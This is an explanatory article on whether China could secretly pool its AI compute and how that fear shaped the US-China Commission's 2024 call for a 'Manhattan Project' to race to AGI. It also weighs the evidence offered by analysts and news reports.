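# Uncertainty about Chinese compute pooling and the US case for racing to advanced AI

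## What is compute pooling, and why would it matter if China did it in secret?

Compute pooling means bringing AI chips that belong to many organisations under one authority to serve one project. The term comes up mostly in American debates about China. China has fewer AI chips than the United States, but it might match the largest American developer if its government put most of the country's chips behind a single AI model, and some US analysts say Beijing could do this in secret. This worry is relevant to a broader American argument for building advanced AI as fast as possible. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the best-known official version of that argument in November 2024, when it called for a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

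### Chips and how analysts count them

Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI systems. Most of it comes from AI accelerators, chips built for the vast amounts of arithmetic that AI models need, such as the American Nvidia H100 and the Chinese Huawei Ascend 910C. Developers make a model by training it, which means adjusting its internal numbers using huge quantities of data. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale anyone has reached. The leading AI supercomputer in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips, hardware worth about $7 billion and a power demand of 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of 500 such machines. The survey also found that performance was doubling every nine months, so a leading supercomputer today would be much more powerful than Colossus was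 then.

A new chip can do several times the work of an old one, so analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a given set of chips, rather than counting chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, calculates this by comparing chips' top speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion ignores memory and software quality, and Epoch AI calls it approximate, though most accurate for training. It matters a good deal for China because its chips are weaker. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching a cluster of 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take about 300,000 Ascend 910Cs.

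### A national total and a single project

National chip totals can mislead. In a hypothetical case, Country A has 10 million chips, split equally among five firms, and Country B has 3 million chips of the same quality. A has more than three times as many chips as B. But if B's government takes two-thirds of the country's chips for one project, that project has 2 million, as many as each firm in A.

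Real American compute is also split among several owners, though less neatly. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Ownership doesn't show how much compute each lab can use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, while Google and Meta give their frontier labs only part of their fleets. RAND notes that American companies have put only a fraction of their compute into frontier training, and compares chips to production lines in a factory. A firm with fewer lines can still make one flagship product, but it makes fewer products, at higher cost, and reaches fewer customers.

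So B might need even fewer than 2 million chips to match A's best model. But B's other companies, its hospitals and its universities would have to share the million chips left over. Pooling would also only bring B level with one firm in A. If A's government pooled as well, it would have 10 million chips to B's 3 million. The example also assumes that B's chips can work on one model together once they are under one authority, which depends on what kind of pooling B has done.

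### Three meanings of "pooling"

Writers on China use "pooling" for three very different things: routing jobs, gathering chips at one site, and training jointly across several sites.

A public computing network routes each customer's job to a data centre with spare capacity. *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026), an article in the Communist Party's newspaper People's Daily, describes a radiologist in Hubei province who uploads CT images and gets a preliminary assessment in under ten seconds. The article adds that such a network moves data and tasks, not computing power itself. Routing can serve many customers, but none of them gets a bigger machine than the largest single site can offer, so routing alone doesn't increase the size of the biggest possible training run. It could help indirectly if a scheduler moved all other jobs off a large cluster so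 that one project could use the whole cluster.

Gathering means putting more chips in one place and wiring them together. This gives a single project more training power, up to a point. Each chip in a training run does part of the work on one model and must keep exchanging results with the others, so the links between chips matter as well as their number. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, with present technology, a three-month run stops being efficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ calculations, because moving the data starts to take longer than doing the calculations. A recent Chinese example of gathering is Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 domestically made accelerator cards completed in Zhengzhou in July 2026. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* reports that it fills a 2,000-square-metre facility and contains more than 1,600 kilometres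 of cable. Sugon 8000 has half as many cards as Colossus had sixteen months earlier, but the card count alone isn't enough to work out how many H100s it would match.

In joint training, several sites work on the same model at the same time. This also gives one project more training power, and the state doesn't have to move any hardware, but data has to travel further. American companies already do this. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model across more than one data centre, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* cautions that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. Shetty, DeVito and colleagues (2026), a team from Harvard and Meta, draw on Meta's experience of running training jobs across a few data centres that house hundreds of thousands of chips.

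Could it work at the scale of a country? Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* worked through a hypothetical run that would draw 10 gigawatts at 23 sites along 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable, and judged it technically feasible. The dedicated cable is essential. Groups that train models over the ordinary internet have managed it with about a thousand times less compute than frontier models use, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*

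Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories, a research centre backed by the city of Nanjing and its province, wrote in October 2026 that tests linking sites 2,000 kilometres apart had reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. His article appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, and Ginger River Review published a translation in *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power*. The figure is Liu's own, and his article argues for building such links. The figure also means little without the number of chips at each site, since two small clusters are far easier to synchronise than two huge ones.

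### China's national computing network

The Chinese programme that looks most like pooling is the National Integrated Computing Power Network (also translated as "National Unified"). The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, launched it in 2021, partly to shift data processing to western China, where land and electricity are cheap. The network gained a second use when Washington began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. *China's AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, by MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes the network's purpose as making the most of the chips China has, both domestic ones and stockpiled American ones.

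The network is built around eight regional hubs and ten large data-centre clusters. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) describes it as following earlier national schemes that moved water, electricity and gas across the country. The government has since made it a higher priority. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 replaces the term "data centres" with "computing power" and ties the subject to the electricity system (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). In April 2026 the leadership made the network one of six national infrastructure priorities, alongside water and the power grid. In November three agencies issued a roadmap to 2030 that provides for clusters of more than 10,000 accelerator cards, faster links between the hubs and the places that need their computing power, and one national platform to monitor and schedule computing (Global Times, *China Unveils 2030 Roadmap for Next-generation Networks,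 Eyes 6G Rollout*, 2026).

Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that officials were drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years, mostly from government debt. State companies would do most of the building, and two of them, China Mobile and China Telecom, would operate most of the data centres. The sites would form one connected network by 2028. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and described an early draft, so the numbers may well change. The draft also leaves out spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent, and Bloomberg could not establish how their data centres would fit in. This omission matters for pooling because a project that could not use the private firms' chips would be much smaller.

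China's national computing network mostly routes computing jobs today. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a national platform that exists to "centrally pool the nation's computing resources". The platform is a marketplace with more than 10,000 business users, over 200 service providers and some 2,000 products for sale. The planning agency's spokesperson said in June 2026 that market forces would play a decisive role in the network, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*.

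Some prominent Chinese scientists want more than a marketplace. Liu's article proposes joining the nation's computing centres into "one immense supercomputer". MERICS quotes Zhang Yunquan, a computer scientist and delegate to China's national political advisory body, who complained that too many rival models had scattered the country's compute. He called for state-led teams modelled on "Two Bombs, One Satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite. These proposals show that a concentrated national effort has respectable backers in China, but not that anyone has started one.

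Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, which the Guangdong and Shenzhen governments set up in 2018, is the institution that comes closest to pooling compute for model training. Its director, Gao Wen, has long described this as its job. In a slide in *The Open-Source Ecosystem and Data-Sharing Security System* (Gao 2020), he promised enough computing power to train large models. The laboratory and Huawei lead China Computing Net, a grid meant to connect AI computing centres and supercomputers that use different kinds of chips, and to supply computing power like electricity. According to MERICS, the laboratory's machines helped Huawei develop the PanGu language models, and it has trained its own open model, PengCheng Mind. A state laboratory has therefore openly pooled money, staff and chips to train models.

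Peng Cheng also runs the test platform for monitoring and scheduling the national network. People's Daily reported that in June 2026 the platform covered about 72% of China's AI computing capacity, or 1,370 exaflops. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second. Chips run faster on less precise numbers, and the figure was given without its numerical precision, so it can't be reliably converted into H100-equivalents. The platform tracks where chips are and how busy they are, which is less than being able to command them. The industry ministry announced in September that coordinated monitoring now worked nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026), yet the November roadmap still lists a unified platform for monitoring and scheduling among the things to build. A China Mobile manager told People's Daily that it was still an open question whether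 the network needs a single scheduling authority and how its members should share the benefits.

Outside observers mostly report fragmentation. A July 2025 Reuters story in the Malay Mail (2025) described a glut of data centres backed by local governments, and official plans for a state-run cloud service to sell the surplus. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* named delays over long distances and mismatched hardware as the main obstacles, since Nvidia's and Huawei's chips run on different software. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, from an Australian defence think tank, still found idle centres and local governments building in competition with one another in 2026, and President Xi Jinping warned against disorderly expansion in October.

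It is unclear how much this should reassure a worried American. Mismatched chips in scattered buildings are hard to combine in one training run, but idle chips are the easiest to requisition, because nobody loses much when the state takes them. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, predicted in AIwire (2025) that the government would take over failing data centres and reassign them to more capable operators. The government would be doing this for ordinary business reasons, but fewer operators would still control more of the chips.

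### Secret pooling and the pressure to race

The national network is a public programme with press conferences and published capacity figures. Secret pooling would mean gathering chips or training jointly for one project without outside governments and analysts detecting it while it is under way. The network is not evidence that such a project exists, nor that it doesn't, since a government with a hidden project would presumably keep building the public network. But the network does make pooling easier over time, because it adds fast cable between the hubs and gives the state a register of who has which chips.

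Secrecy matters because the other side has to plan without knowing how large the biggest project is. In the invented example, suppose officials in A know that B has 3 million chips in total but cannot see how B uses them. B's largest project could have 300,000 chips, if ten projects share them equally, or 2 million, if the state has pooled two-thirds. Real officials are also unsure of the total, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* stresses. The officials in A might make a worst-case assumption, which means planning for the most dangerous possibility they cannot rule out. They would then act as though B had 2 million chips at work in one project.

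The possibility of secret pooling can easily lead to race pressure, the push to build advanced AI faster or with less caution because a rival might get there first. The argument is that China could pool its chips and the United States might not notice, so the United States should assume that this is happening and race. In most versions of the argument, the race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across all cognitive tasks, though definitions vary.

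This raises the questions of whether the uncertainty justifies racing and whether reducing it would ease the pressure to race. That China could pool compute in secret and the US might not notice are only possibilities, while racing has downsides whether or not a hidden project exists. Better detection might not ease the pressure, because it could uncover a real project or raise a false alarm.

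## What did the Commission recommend in 2024, and on what evidence?

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000, when it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and wanted the consequences monitored. Party leaders in Congress appoint the commissioners, who usually hold six hearings a year and then publish a report of about 800 pages, according to commissioners Michael Kuiken and Leland Miller in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. The Commission's recommendations take effect only if Congress or the president acts on them.

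The commissioners unanimously approved their *2024 Annual Report to Congress* and released it on 19 November 2024, two weeks after Donald Trump won his second term. They made 32 recommendations, voted to treat ten as particularly important, and put the AGI project first. In her *Opening Statement* (2024), Robin Cleveland, then the chairman, named AI only in a list of technologies and did not mention AGI, though she left most security matters to her vice chair.

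### What the "Manhattan Project" would do

In a very short proposal in the report's third chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The Commission named two specific measures for the new program, multiyear contracts and a "DX" priority rating.

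The contracts would go to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress mostly funds federal agencies one year at a time, and officials generally can't promise a company money that Congress has not yet approved. This is a problem for a company that wants the government as a data-centre customer, because a data centre takes years to build and longer to pay for itself. A multiyear contract commits the government to buying for several years and can provide compensation if Congress later withdraws the money. With such a contract, a company could justify building a very large cluster for the government.

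The DX rating comes from the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of rules that lets the government move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Orders with a DO rating go ahead of ordinary commercial orders, and orders with a DX rating go ahead of everything else. If an American factory had an unrated order for transformers from a hospital, a DO order from an Army base and a DX order from an AGI data centre, it would have to supply the data centre first, then the base, then the hospital. The Commission wanted the secretary of defense to give the DX rating to items across the "artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could cover chips and servers as well as power equipment.

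A DX rating would steer scarce new hardware towards one national project by putting its orders first, which is some of what American analysts fear Beijing could do by command. It would not affect chips that companies already own, and it would have limited reach abroad. The rules apply to companies in the United States, so they could make Nvidia prioritise the programme's orders but could not compel TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes almost all of the most advanced chips.

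The Commission did not specify a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the programme. Kuiken, a former Senate aide who proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, told Axios in February 2025 that they had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He pictured contracts with AI companies, and pointed out that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also used contracts with industry. On this reading, the name refers more to scale and urgency than to a secret laboratory. The recommendation also leaves unclear whether the programme would pool American compute. Congress could fund a single cluster, or it could split the same money among competing companies and leave the country's compute as divided as before.

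### The evidence on Chinese compute

The Commission's analysis of AI in chapter 3 runs to about 26 pages, and most of its material on compute points to American strength. The Commission found that the United States led in total compute and cloud computing, and that with its allies it led in the advanced chips that AI needs. It cited an August 2024 estimate from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that Chinese firms were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Huawei claimed that its Ascend 910B could reach 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, a chip from the generation before the H100. The 910B's successor, the 910C, had run into production delays. Chinese factories also had low yields, meaning that a large share of their chips were flawed. The Commission judged that China was unlikely to catch up on its own in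 making high-end AI chips at scale, at least with existing technology.

It also quoted two analysts of Chinese technology, Paul Triolo and Kendra Schaefer. They said that OpenAI, Google and Meta were building clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced Nvidia chips, and that collecting that many was "largely out of reach for Chinese technology platforms and start-ups".

This last judgement is about companies, and the Commission didn't ask whether the Chinese state could gather computing power that they could not. Its pages on AI contain no estimate of how many advanced chips China had or how many a single state project could use. They give the Chinese government's target of raising national computing power from 197 exaflops in 2023 to 300 in 2025, but not the numerical precision needed to convert those figures into H100-equivalents. China's industry ministry claimed that the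 country ranked second in computing power, behind the United States, but gave no figure for the American total.

The chapter discusses pooling as public policy. The Commission described the National Integrated Computing Power Network as an effort to "pool and allocate compute". It based this description on published Chinese plans and official statements. In June 2024, the head of China's National Data Administration announced that the government had put about $6.2 billion into a related programme to build data centres in western China, and that companies and other sources had added more than $28.4 billion.

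A footnote in the chapter deals more directly with advanced chips. Citing the Wall Street Journal, the Commission reported that at least 16 local governments were offering companies coupons for cheap processing power at large state-run data centres, where officials had pooled scarce supplies of these chips. The state had therefore collected hardware that private firms struggled to get, but it was sharing access among many companies rather than reserving it for one project. A government could redirect chips in its own buildings more easily than it could seize them from Alibaba, so the footnote is some evidence that China could pool compute, though not that it was doing so for AGI.

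Other passages suggest that Chinese AI development was spread across many companies. About 50 Chinese companies were developing AI models in June 2024. Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, complained the following month that there were too many models and that they wasted computing power.

The Commission's discussion of compute that Washington might fail to see was mostly about the cloud. Export controls cover the sale of a chip, but a Chinese company can rent time on a chip that stays in another country. iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that Washington blacklisted in 2019, was renting Nvidia A100s. A company in Australia had set up an H100 service partly to serve Chinese customers. The Commission warned that the US government had no comprehensive power to stop this. Such rentals are a serious problem for export controls and make China's real computing power harder to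 estimate. But they don't fit well with the fear of a hidden state project, because a government that wanted to hide its AGI programme from the Americans would be unwise to train it on the servers of a US company like Amazon.

Some of the chapter supports the alarm. The Commission recalled that China had built its atomic bomb by 1964 through a concentrated national effort, Project 596, and that later state programmes had produced what was for a time the world's fastest supercomputer. It noted that military and intelligence uses probably need only a fraction of the AI infrastructure that the commercial market does. China could therefore be far behind in total compute and still have enough for its armed forces. But the point about military needs is a weak argument about AGI, because a frontier training run needs a great many chips even if image analysis for drones needs few.

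The Commission also described an AI model that Chinese internet regulators had based on President Xi Jinping's political philosophy, and took it as a sign that the Communist Party wanted to experiment with centralised control of AI as a strategic asset. The model was a chatbot that drew its answers from a fixed pool of official documents, so it seems unlikely to be the start of a Chinese Manhattan Project.

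The Commission did not allege in these pages on AI that China was pooling compute in secret, or that it could do so without the United States noticing. It also did not mention AGI there. It drew partly on a hearing it held in February 2024 on emerging technologies, but the testimony it cited in its pages on innovation policy, AI and quantum technology dealt with research funding, online influence campaigns and quantum computing. A reader of the analysis alone would conclude that China was investing heavily, was behind on chips and models, and was trying hard to catch up. Justifying a crash programme for AGI would take further argument.

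### Is China "racing towards AGI"?

Commissioner Jacob Helberg made a much stronger claim on the day of the report's release, telling Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Tong, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*). Helberg was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, an American software company that sells to the military. He argued that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and he suggested faster permits for data centres as one way the government could help.

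Garrison Lovely, a journalist, objected within hours in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published in Obsolete. He had looked through the 793-page report for evidence behind Helberg's claim and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. He asked why the Commission would have left out solid evidence of a Chinese race if it had any. Helberg had not responded to his request for comment when the article was published.

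Lovely also examined the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which American writers often cite as proof of China's ambitions. The plan aims for China to lead the world in AI by 2030, but its target for the size of the industry was 1 trillion yuan, which Lovely thought looked like ordinary industrial growth rather than the upheaval people expect from AGI. He argued that wanting a world-leading AI industry is different from trying to build AGI, and that Helberg had given evidence only of the first, if that. He did not claim to know that China wasn't racing.

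Lovely seems to be right on this central point, at least judging by the Commission's own pages on AI. Helberg's sentence is also ambiguous, because "China" could mean Chinese companies or the Chinese state. Companies pursuing AGI would be doing what American companies already do, so only a state effort would be a counterpart to the Manhattan Project.

Lovely also complained that the Commission had made elementary technical mistakes. It referred to "ChatGPT-3", which has never existed, called OpenAI "a closed model", although OpenAI is a company, and wrote that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". The report does contain these errors, but they don't much weaken its findings on compute, which rest on outside estimates of chips and factories. Lovely wrongly said that the whole report has 344 endnotes, when chapter 3 alone has more than that.

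The Commission's most important mistake is in its definition of AGI. It defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that equalled a typical person at everything would meet the first criterion but not the second. This inconsistency matters mainly because Congress would be paying companies to deliver AGI, and nobody could tell from the definition when they had done so or when the race was over.

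There is some evidence against Helberg's claim, though it isn't strong either. Lovely later added a comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who relayed what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, researchers and officials in China in 2024. Hsu, who had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West, reported that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and little official interest in an AI arms race, partly because people were confident that China could copy any breakthrough within a few years. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, stated in his *Testimony* (2026) to a House committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. His view deserves more weight than impressions from a trip. But both men were describing what outsiders can observe, and they would probably miss a well-hidden project.

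### Kuiken's argument from surprise

Kuiken defended the recommendation differently. At a hearing on the report, he called it "critical" to be the first mover on AGI and warned that the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" if the Chinese government got there first (The Washington Times, 2024). This claim about the stakes could be true even if China had no AGI programme, and by itself it gives no reason to think that China is close to AGI.

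In the interview with Axios three months later, the reporter asked Kuiken whether DeepSeek had increased his sense of urgency. The Chinese company's cheap and capable model had startled American investors a few weeks earlier. Kuiken recalled telling his fellow commissioners, when he first proposed the project, that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by how advanced China is and how fast it is moving. He went on to say that they should act decisively, without waiting for the intelligence agencies to tell them that China was further ahead than anyone had thought.

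This is a worst-case assumption, or very close to one, and according to Kuiken it was part of the case for the project from the beginning. He did not mention compute pooling, but fear of secret pooling leads to a race by the same steps.

Lovely's criticism doesn't really address this argument. He wanted evidence that China was racing, and Kuiken's case doesn't depend on any. That makes it harder to refute, but it's also a weakness, because if policymakers decide in advance not to rely on intelligence, no report from the intelligence agencies can reassure them. The same argument would also apply to quantum computing and biotechnology, where China could surprise the United States too, and not every possible surprise can justify a Manhattan Project.

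DeepSeek is also an odd example of the danger. It surprised many Americans, but it was a private company that released its model for anyone to download. The surprise showed that outsiders could misjudge Chinese engineers, but not that they could miss a vast state project.

The Commission's division of labor may help explain why the same chapter contains a cautious analysis and such a bold recommendation. Miller told ChinaTalk that the commissioners drive the agenda, while the staff do the research and commonly push back when they think the evidence won't support something. The pages on compute read like the staff's work, with a source for almost every claim. The recommendations have no sources, and the AGI proposal came from a commissioner who thought the country shouldn't wait for evidence. Miller was speaking about the Commission in general, though, so it's a guess that the staff had little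 involvement in that proposal.

Neither Kuiken nor Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, said much to Axios about the dangers of racing. When asked about the fear that humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged "risks along the way" but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Schriver was more concerned about complacency while China surged ahead. Both men treated a Chinese lead as the main alternative to an American race, which is reasonable only if China is racing or would soon start.

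### What happened to the proposal

In early 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the report to Congress and the new administration, while Congress was busy with its budget bill. The Commission's emphasis then changed. In November 2025 it unanimously adopted a new report whose first recommendation was a single federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. This body would bring together the offices that run export controls and sanctions, which now sit in several departments. China was as much the reason for this proposal as for the AGI project, but the evidence was of a different kind. Beijing had publicly restricted rare earth exports that year, so the argument for the new body didn't depend on assuming a surprise.

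In its 2025 report, the Commission again stressed being first, this time in quantum technology. It argued that whoever led in quantum and AI would control the encryption of the digital economy, and it asked Congress for a broad initiative to keep the United States ahead, as Breaking Defense reported in *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

The Commission's 2026 work put less weight on giant training runs. *Two Loops* (March 2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in a list of key terms but was mainly about industrial data. Chinese companies release many of their models openly, and businesses can run these models without enormous clusters. Factories that use them generate data that Chinese developers can learn from. The Commission warned that China might therefore gain an advantage even if controls on training compute succeed. If this is right,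 the size of China's largest possible cluster matters less than the 2024 recommendation implied, because much of the competition would take place in factories.

In August the Commission published a brief on how China turns data into an economic asset. *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha), reported that Kuiken called a national data strategy its most important recommendation. The site is hostile to the Commission and was relaying a Reuters story. It also reported that Kuiken had led a delegation to China in July, the Commission's first visit in seven years, and had complained that the delegation could not get many of the meetings it wanted. By October he was the Commission's vice chair, so he had gained influence there while giving a data strategy priority over the AGI project he had proposed.

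The *2026 Annual Report to Congress* appeared on 18 November and covered the "AI tech stack", the layers from chips up to applications. It contains 30 recommendations, ten of which the Commission marked as key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Two years on, the Commission still found a significant gap in computing power, which it attributed mainly to American export controls, as UA.News reported in *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, drawing on CNBC. It found that China's military was seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips and that Chinese companies were using them remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule that month to block this remote access, which the Commission had warned about in 2024.

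Two reports from the House of Representatives in 2026 also treated China as the central problem and focused on what China takes or sells. In April a House committee backed several pending bills to limit Chinese access to American chips, computing power and chipmaking tools, as Whitford reported in *US House committee urges stricter controls to win AI chip race* (2026). In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) examined Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found that American businesses already use them widely. It attributed much of China's apparent progress to capabilities Chinese developers had extracted from American models. Its recommendations begin with building an American alternative, which would mean competing with a product that already exists and that customers can compare for themselves.

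The Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme, comes closest to the Commission's proposal in name. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, from which the department's national laboratories grew. The order instructs the department to combine the laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data and new AI models in one platform. The stated aim is to speed up scientific discovery in fields such as energy and materials. Rivalry is part of the justification, since the order opens by describing America as in a race for global technology dominance, but the order doesn't rest on a claim that a rival is about to reach AGI. The mission is also a modest case of compute pooling by the American government, which announced it publicly and left the big AI companies in control of their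 own chips.

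## Who has claimed that China could pool compute in secret, and what did they conclude?

Kuiken told his fellow commissioners to expect surprises from China, but he didn't say what they might be. Dylan Patel, who runs the AI hardware research firm SemiAnalysis, described a specific one in autumn 2024. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that President Xi Jinping could send every AI chip in China to one site, and that he didn't think Americans would notice. Dylan Patel discussed export controls as a policy but did not call for an American Manhattan Project.

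People who think China could hide a giant AI project have wanted to restrict its supply of chips. The call for a Manhattan Project in the United States comes mostly from other people, who mostly justify it by citing espionage, energy or the general danger of a Chinese lead. Kuiken comes closest to combining the two arguments.

### Could China hide a giant cluster?

The podcast conversation began with the question of what Xi would do if he were "scaling-pilled", Silicon Valley slang for being convinced that more compute reliably produces better AI. Patel answered that Xi would have to centralise China's chips. American chips were spread over several rival developers, but China's were spread even more thinly, and no Chinese company was publicly known to have a cluster as big as the largest American ones. Yet by Patel's count, Nvidia was still legally selling China more than a million weakened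 chips a year, when the largest training clusters had about 100,000. Patel also thought electricity would not hold the project up, because China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months, when the United States had none of that size.

Patel then brought up secrecy himself. He argued that China builds so many factories and power stations that one more huge consumer of electricity would hardly stand out, and that existing heavy industry could hide it.

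This is plausible for a building and its power supply, but a secret project would also have to hide the diversion of chips. If every chip went to one site, Alibaba, Tencent and everyone else would stop getting any, and their customers and suppliers would presumably wonder why. Taking fewer chips would attract less attention but produce a smaller cluster. Patel didn't discuss this trade-off. He was talking off the cuff, in a conversation with a lot of jokes, and when he came to a concrete example he said only that he didn't know whether outsiders could tell. The podcast's other guest, who runs the semiconductor channel Asianometry under the name Jon Y, thought a huge cluster would attract attention and perhaps sabotage.

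Patel claimed that China was able to centralise its chips. He said repeatedly that it had not done so, and he thought its leaders clearly weren't convinced that scaling would work. He also thought centralising could have drawbacks. The state might crush independent companies like DeepSeek, and with fewer teams trying out ideas, researchers would find fewer ways to get more from each chip. Jon Y raised the possibility of an incompetent bureaucrat in charge and a single point of failure. Patel's view of Chinese intentions may be out of date, because it is two years old and Beijing has since made its computing network a national priority.

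The host concluded that if China can hide the building, the way to limit Chinese AI must be to limit the chips. Patel largely agreed. He thought that controls on chip sales worked fairly well and that smugglers could move only small quantities, but that controls on chipmaking machinery were leaky. China had recently provided about 48% of the revenue of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced of these machines. Patel also complained that Washington was blocking chips worse than those China could make, and he seemed to favour selling slightly better ones, presumably to weaken demand for Chinese chips. This suggests that he did not believe a secret mega-project was already under way.

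Barath Harithas, then a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, raised the same worry in a policy paper, *Securing the AGI Laurel*. He seems to have written it around the end of 2024, since it treats American chip counts for that date as projections. He argued that national totals are misleading because the key question is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match the American leaders. He compared this to nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons to deter its rival but doesn't need to match the rival's total. By his numbers, China could already match the largest American training clusters and might keep up for some time.

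Harithas went further than Patel by predicting what Beijing would do. He expected China to centralise its compute, and thought it might disguise large clusters as ordinary industry and would probably hide breakthroughs until it had fully developed them. The United States might then discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. He also suggested that the published target for China's national computing network might be "a calculated feint", high enough to signal ambition but low enough not to provoke the strongest American response.

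Harithas wrote this part of the paper from the viewpoint of an imagined Chinese planner and reasoned from what such a planner ought to want. He wasn't reporting something he knew to be happening. He doesn't explain where the one to two years come from, and the figure covers technological advances in general, so it isn't an estimate of how long a cluster could stay hidden. His secrecy claim also isn't really independent of Patel's, because his chip counts come from Patel's firm and his examples of possible cover are nearly the same as the ones Patel gave on the podcast.

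The paper supports export controls. Harithas thought that pooling would work for China only for a while, because a frontier model might need millions of chips by 2030, and a mix of smuggled, weakened and domestic ones would no longer be enough. Controls would make that shortage harder to overcome. They also work even if nobody detects a hidden cluster, since they reduce the number of chips that could go into it. Harithas wanted American industrial policy to widen the gap with China and push the United States towards AGI, but he proposed no crash programme. He ended by worrying most about an unexpected technical shortcut, which might not need a giant cluster.

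Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, gave a reason to doubt that Beijing would want such a project. On the podcast Your Undivided Attention, he argued that a government that had a few million leading chips and was planning a Manhattan Project probably wouldn't be telling local officials all over the country to use AI in healthcare and manufacturing. A determined state could do this as a distraction, but it would leave fewer chips for training, and China doesn't have many to spare. Another guest, Selena Xu, said that people in Chinese AI were trying to make a profit, not build AGI. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) disagree, describing AGI as a goal of DeepSeek, other Chinese companies and the national government. Even if they are right, Beijing might not pursue AGI through one secret project.

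### The "dark compute" story

In April 2026, the South China Morning Post ran a story about hidden Chinese compute, which the Malaysian newspaper The Star reprinted as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates*. The reprint cites unnamed experts who suspect that China has a "dark pool" of computing power. This sounds like a claim about how much compute China has now, and a much more dramatic one than anything Patel or Harithas said.

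The newspaper got the number by comparing the industry ministry's announced total for China's AI computing power with the Chinese machines on the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ministry's total was more than 6,000 times larger. But China has stopped submitting its most advanced machines to the ranking, as the list's co-founder Jack Dongarra told the South China Morning Post in 2023. The ministry's figure also counts less precise calculations than the Top500 does. By the story's own conversion, it would shrink by a factor of eight to sixteen on the Top500's standard, which would reduce the gap to roughly 400 to 700 times.

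Even that smaller ratio is little evidence of secrecy, because it compares a national total that includes commercial data centres with a short list of scientific supercomputers. Analysts who estimate Chinese AI compute don't rely on the Top500 anyway. Harithas, for example, counted chips, so the ministry's announcement is no reason to scale up his count. The caveat that the two figures are not directly comparable appears in the story but not in its headline.

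The story correctly reports that China publishes less about its best supercomputers than it used to, which makes individual machines harder to check. But the ministry announced the "dark" total publicly, and a total doesn't show how many chips any one project can use. Nobody in the story draws a policy conclusion, either about export controls or about an American project.

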